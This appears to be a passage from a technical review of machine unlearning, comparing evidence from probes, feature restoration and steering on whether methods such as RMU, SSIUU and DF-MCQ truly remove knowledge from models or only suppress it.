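| RMU | 52.6 | 75.5 | 14.3 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.3 |

Accuracy started at zero because the test included only questions that the unlearned model had answered wrongly. Each question has three options, so a model that started guessing at random would reach about 33%. The high scores for gradient ascent and RMU in the first two columns are good evidence that knowledge survived, but the last column doesn't provide such evidence because none of its scores is above chance.

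SSIUU adds a penalty to the unlearning loss at each training step t:

$$\lambda\sum_{i\in\mathcal{I}^-}\sum_{(x,y)}\left\lVert A_i^{\,t-1}-A_i^{\,t}\right\rVert$$

The first sum covers neurons with negative attributions, and the second covers the questions and answers in the forget set. The penalty discourages changes in negative influence, so training has to lower the answer's probability mainly by weakening neurons' support for it.

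Yang and colleagues also applied the model's output matrix to its intermediate hidden states and compared the right answer with a random wrong one. After gradient difference, the right answer was more probable in only about 20% of cases in layers 18 to 27, so always choosing the less probable answer would be right about 80% of the time. After SSIUU, the figure was about 50%, as expected from a model without the knowledge. This is better evidence for SSIUU than its attribution scores, because the method directly trains the model to control those scores. Other kinds of probe might still find the answer.

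### Obfuscation and DF-MCQ

Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*. Their "probing" consists of asking the model yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, without a classifier on the hidden states. By obfuscation they mean adding false or irrelevant associations that compete with a fact without removing it. A model that had unlearned the fact should be as uncertain about it as one trained without it.

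Their example of obfuscation is WHP+, which trains a model on passages about other people with the target's name substituted. One target was the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, who was born in Rantzau. On questions with five options, the WHP+ model still answered 36.7% correctly about the people it was meant to forget, compared with 74.3% before unlearning and 20% for guessing. It answered yes to every yes-or-no question about them, so its perfect score on true statements isn't evidence of what it knew.

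Sun and colleagues' own method, DF-MCQ, generates 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about each person to be forgotten and trains the model to give every option the same probability. A retain loss keeps the model's answers about other people close to the original ones. After training, the model's accuracy on the five-option questions was 18.9%, and the entropy of its choices was 1.61, the maximum for five options. It also declined to answer 92.7% of open questions about the forgotten people, compared with 9.2% for WHP+.

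The even probabilities are weak evidence of removal, because DF-MCQ trains the model to produce them. The refusals are more interesting because the training questions contained no refusals, but Sun and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until the model refused. When they forced it to choose between yes and no, the model answered yes to 77.6% of true statements and to 58.1% and 65.5% of two sets of false ones. The higher rate for true statements may be a trace of the facts, but it could also be chance, because there were only 23 of them.

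*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) locates and suppresses patterns in the hidden states, but its label of "true erasure" also depends on outputs. The label applies when a model rarely mentions the target's name and gives the name little probability in the first few tokens. Neither study rules out that a suitable probe or further training would recover the facts.

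### Restoring hidden features

Another approach is to edit the hidden states and see whether the answer returns. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, did this with 12 unlearning methods, but only in image classifiers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. They selected the features most specific to a class, such as birds, and confirmed that removing them from the original classifier almost eliminated its ability to recognise birds.

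They then changed each selected feature in the unlearned classifier according to the value it had in the original one:

$$\hat h_j = h_j^{\text{unlearned}} + 10\,\big(h_j^{\text{original}} - h_j^{\text{unlearned}}\big)$$

With SCRUB, accuracy on birds rose from 6% to 100%. Jang and colleagues regard high restored accuracy, which they found for most methods, as evidence of suppression. However, accuracy also rose from 0% to between 95.7% and 99.6% in a classifier retrained without the bird pictures. They attribute this to the classifier's pretraining on a large image collection, which had presumably already taught it what birds look like.

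The intervention also supplies information from the original classifier and greatly amplifies it. If a feature was 3 originally and 1 after unlearning, its new value is 21. Success therefore shows that the later layers can turn these features into the answer "bird", but not that the unlearned classifier still computed the features by itself. EU-K, which resets layers, was the only method with no restoration on either dataset. It may have deleted the knowledge, or the reset layers may have been unable to use the inserted features.

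An intervention has recovered knowledge only if the answer returns in the right cases. In *Hidden, not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained a small network to stop reporting one feature of its input. They then scored how well its output distinguished inputs with the feature from inputs without it, where 0.5 is chance. Restoring a single number in the output layer raised the score from 0.505 to 0.815. Another intervention also made the output larger, but lowered the score to 0.159 because the output responded more strongly when the feature was absent.

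An experiment on language models comes closer to this standard. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) made models unlearn two of the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark, mainly by training them to prefer an "I don't know" reply. They derived one direction from the difference between the hidden states before and after unlearning, and steered the model along it as it answered. This recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90% in Gemma2-9B, in several languages. One direction can't contain the answers to dozens of questions, so the models must have supplied them. Steering may only have stopped the models from refusing, but that would still make this a clear case of suppression.

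### A shift that hides many facts at once

Palit, Draye and colleagues (October 2026) explain how one direction can hide many facts. Their controlled study, *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, used ordinary fine-tuning with no forget loss. They trained a model on two groups of invented biographies, A and B, whose answers came from separate lists, and then on new people whose answers came only from B's list. Recall of the facts in A collapsed, partly recovered without the model seeing A again, and later declined slowly. This is an example of spurious forgetting, in which a model seems to lose facts that it still stores.

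Early in fine-tuning, all the new facts push the model towards the same list of answers. Questions about old and new people have similar wording, so the push moves their hidden states together. If each state h_i moves by the same amount s in the direction u, the differences between them remain:

$$(h_i+s\,u)-(h_j+s\,u)=h_i-h_j$$

The model still distinguishes the old facts, but the shift favors the wrong list of answers. Normalisation, a step that rescales each hidden state to a standard length, makes this worse. If the part specific to a fact has length σ and is perpendicular to the shift, its share of the rescaled state is

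$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2}}$$

When the shift is ten times as long as the specific part, this share is only about 10%. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift interferes with them too, so training reduces it and the old facts return. The later decline comes from changes to individual facts, which accumulate and do not reverse.

Subtracting the common part of the change in the logits eliminated the collapse. In OLMo 2, a pretrained 1-billion-parameter language model, Palit and colleagues removed the single strongest direction from each weight matrix's update. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

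RMU resembles this in one way, because its loss also moves many hidden states towards a single direction and leaves later layers with little to distinguish them. But RMU pulls the states to the same point, whereas a common shift moves them by the same amount. If RMU has covered a fraction κ of the distance to its target c·u, then

$$h_i'-h_j'=(1-\kappa)(h_i-h_j)$$

At κ = 0.9, the differences are a tenth of their former size, and at κ = 1 they are gone from that layer. Unlike a common shift, which can be reversed exactly, a complete collapse of the states to one point is irreversible. Even then, the weights of later layers could still encode the facts, and the model could use them whenever a prompt doesn't trigger the collapse.

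RMU's change also depends on the input text, because the retain loss keeps hidden states for other text in place, while the shift in Palit and colleagues' experiment affected old facts generally. Nothing in the RMU loss would make the change reverse as training continues. Their experiment therefore shows that a model can lose access to many facts that it still stores, but it does not reproduce how RMU works. Removing the strongest direction from an RMU model's weight updates would test how similar the two cases are.

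### Information that the model may not use

Even a well-controlled probe may find information that plays no part in the model's answers. Rupa and Andy found evidence of this in a small model, Pythia-70M. When they removed the direction their probe relied on from the hidden states at one layer, the probe's advantage over its control fell from 0.643 to 0.161 at that layer, but the model still recited the memorised texts. The average log-probability per token fell by at most 0.116, or about an 11% fall in probability.

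Averaged over layers, their probe had an advantage of 0.323 in the trained model and 0.188 in a version of the same model with random weights, which had memorised nothing. More than half of the signal could therefore come from the network's structure. Because the probe detects whether a text is familiar, it could also succeed without access to what the text says.

In other cases, the network does use the knowledge that remains. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that no longer followed some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing text that followed the dropped rules. But when such text appeared in a prompt, they still interpreted it correctly and used it to predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training.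 A language model might similarly stop writing the word "Muggle" but still understand it in someone else's sentence.

The time to suppress the rules was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time to lose the representations was inversely proportional to its square. Halving the learning rate would double the time to suppress the rules and quadruple the time to lose the representations. Unlearning runs are short, so they may often end after the rules are suppressed but before the representations are lost, though Luo and colleagues did not use a forget loss.

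A trace can also help a model relearn something even when it isn't enough to answer a question. *Lost but not erased* (2026) trained speech models on German, switched them to another language, and later retrained them on German. They reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than models learning German for the first time.

The objection therefore holds against some probes but not against hidden-state evidence in general. It is strongest when users see only the model's answers. Someone with the weights can attach a new decoder, so whether the model's own output layer uses the information matters less. If a decoder can recover a fact from the hidden states, and did not learn that fact during its own training, then the fact has not been removed under the definition of removal. An answer-writing probe would meet this condition if it recovered much more from an unlearned model than from a retrained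 one, on authors absent from the probe's training.
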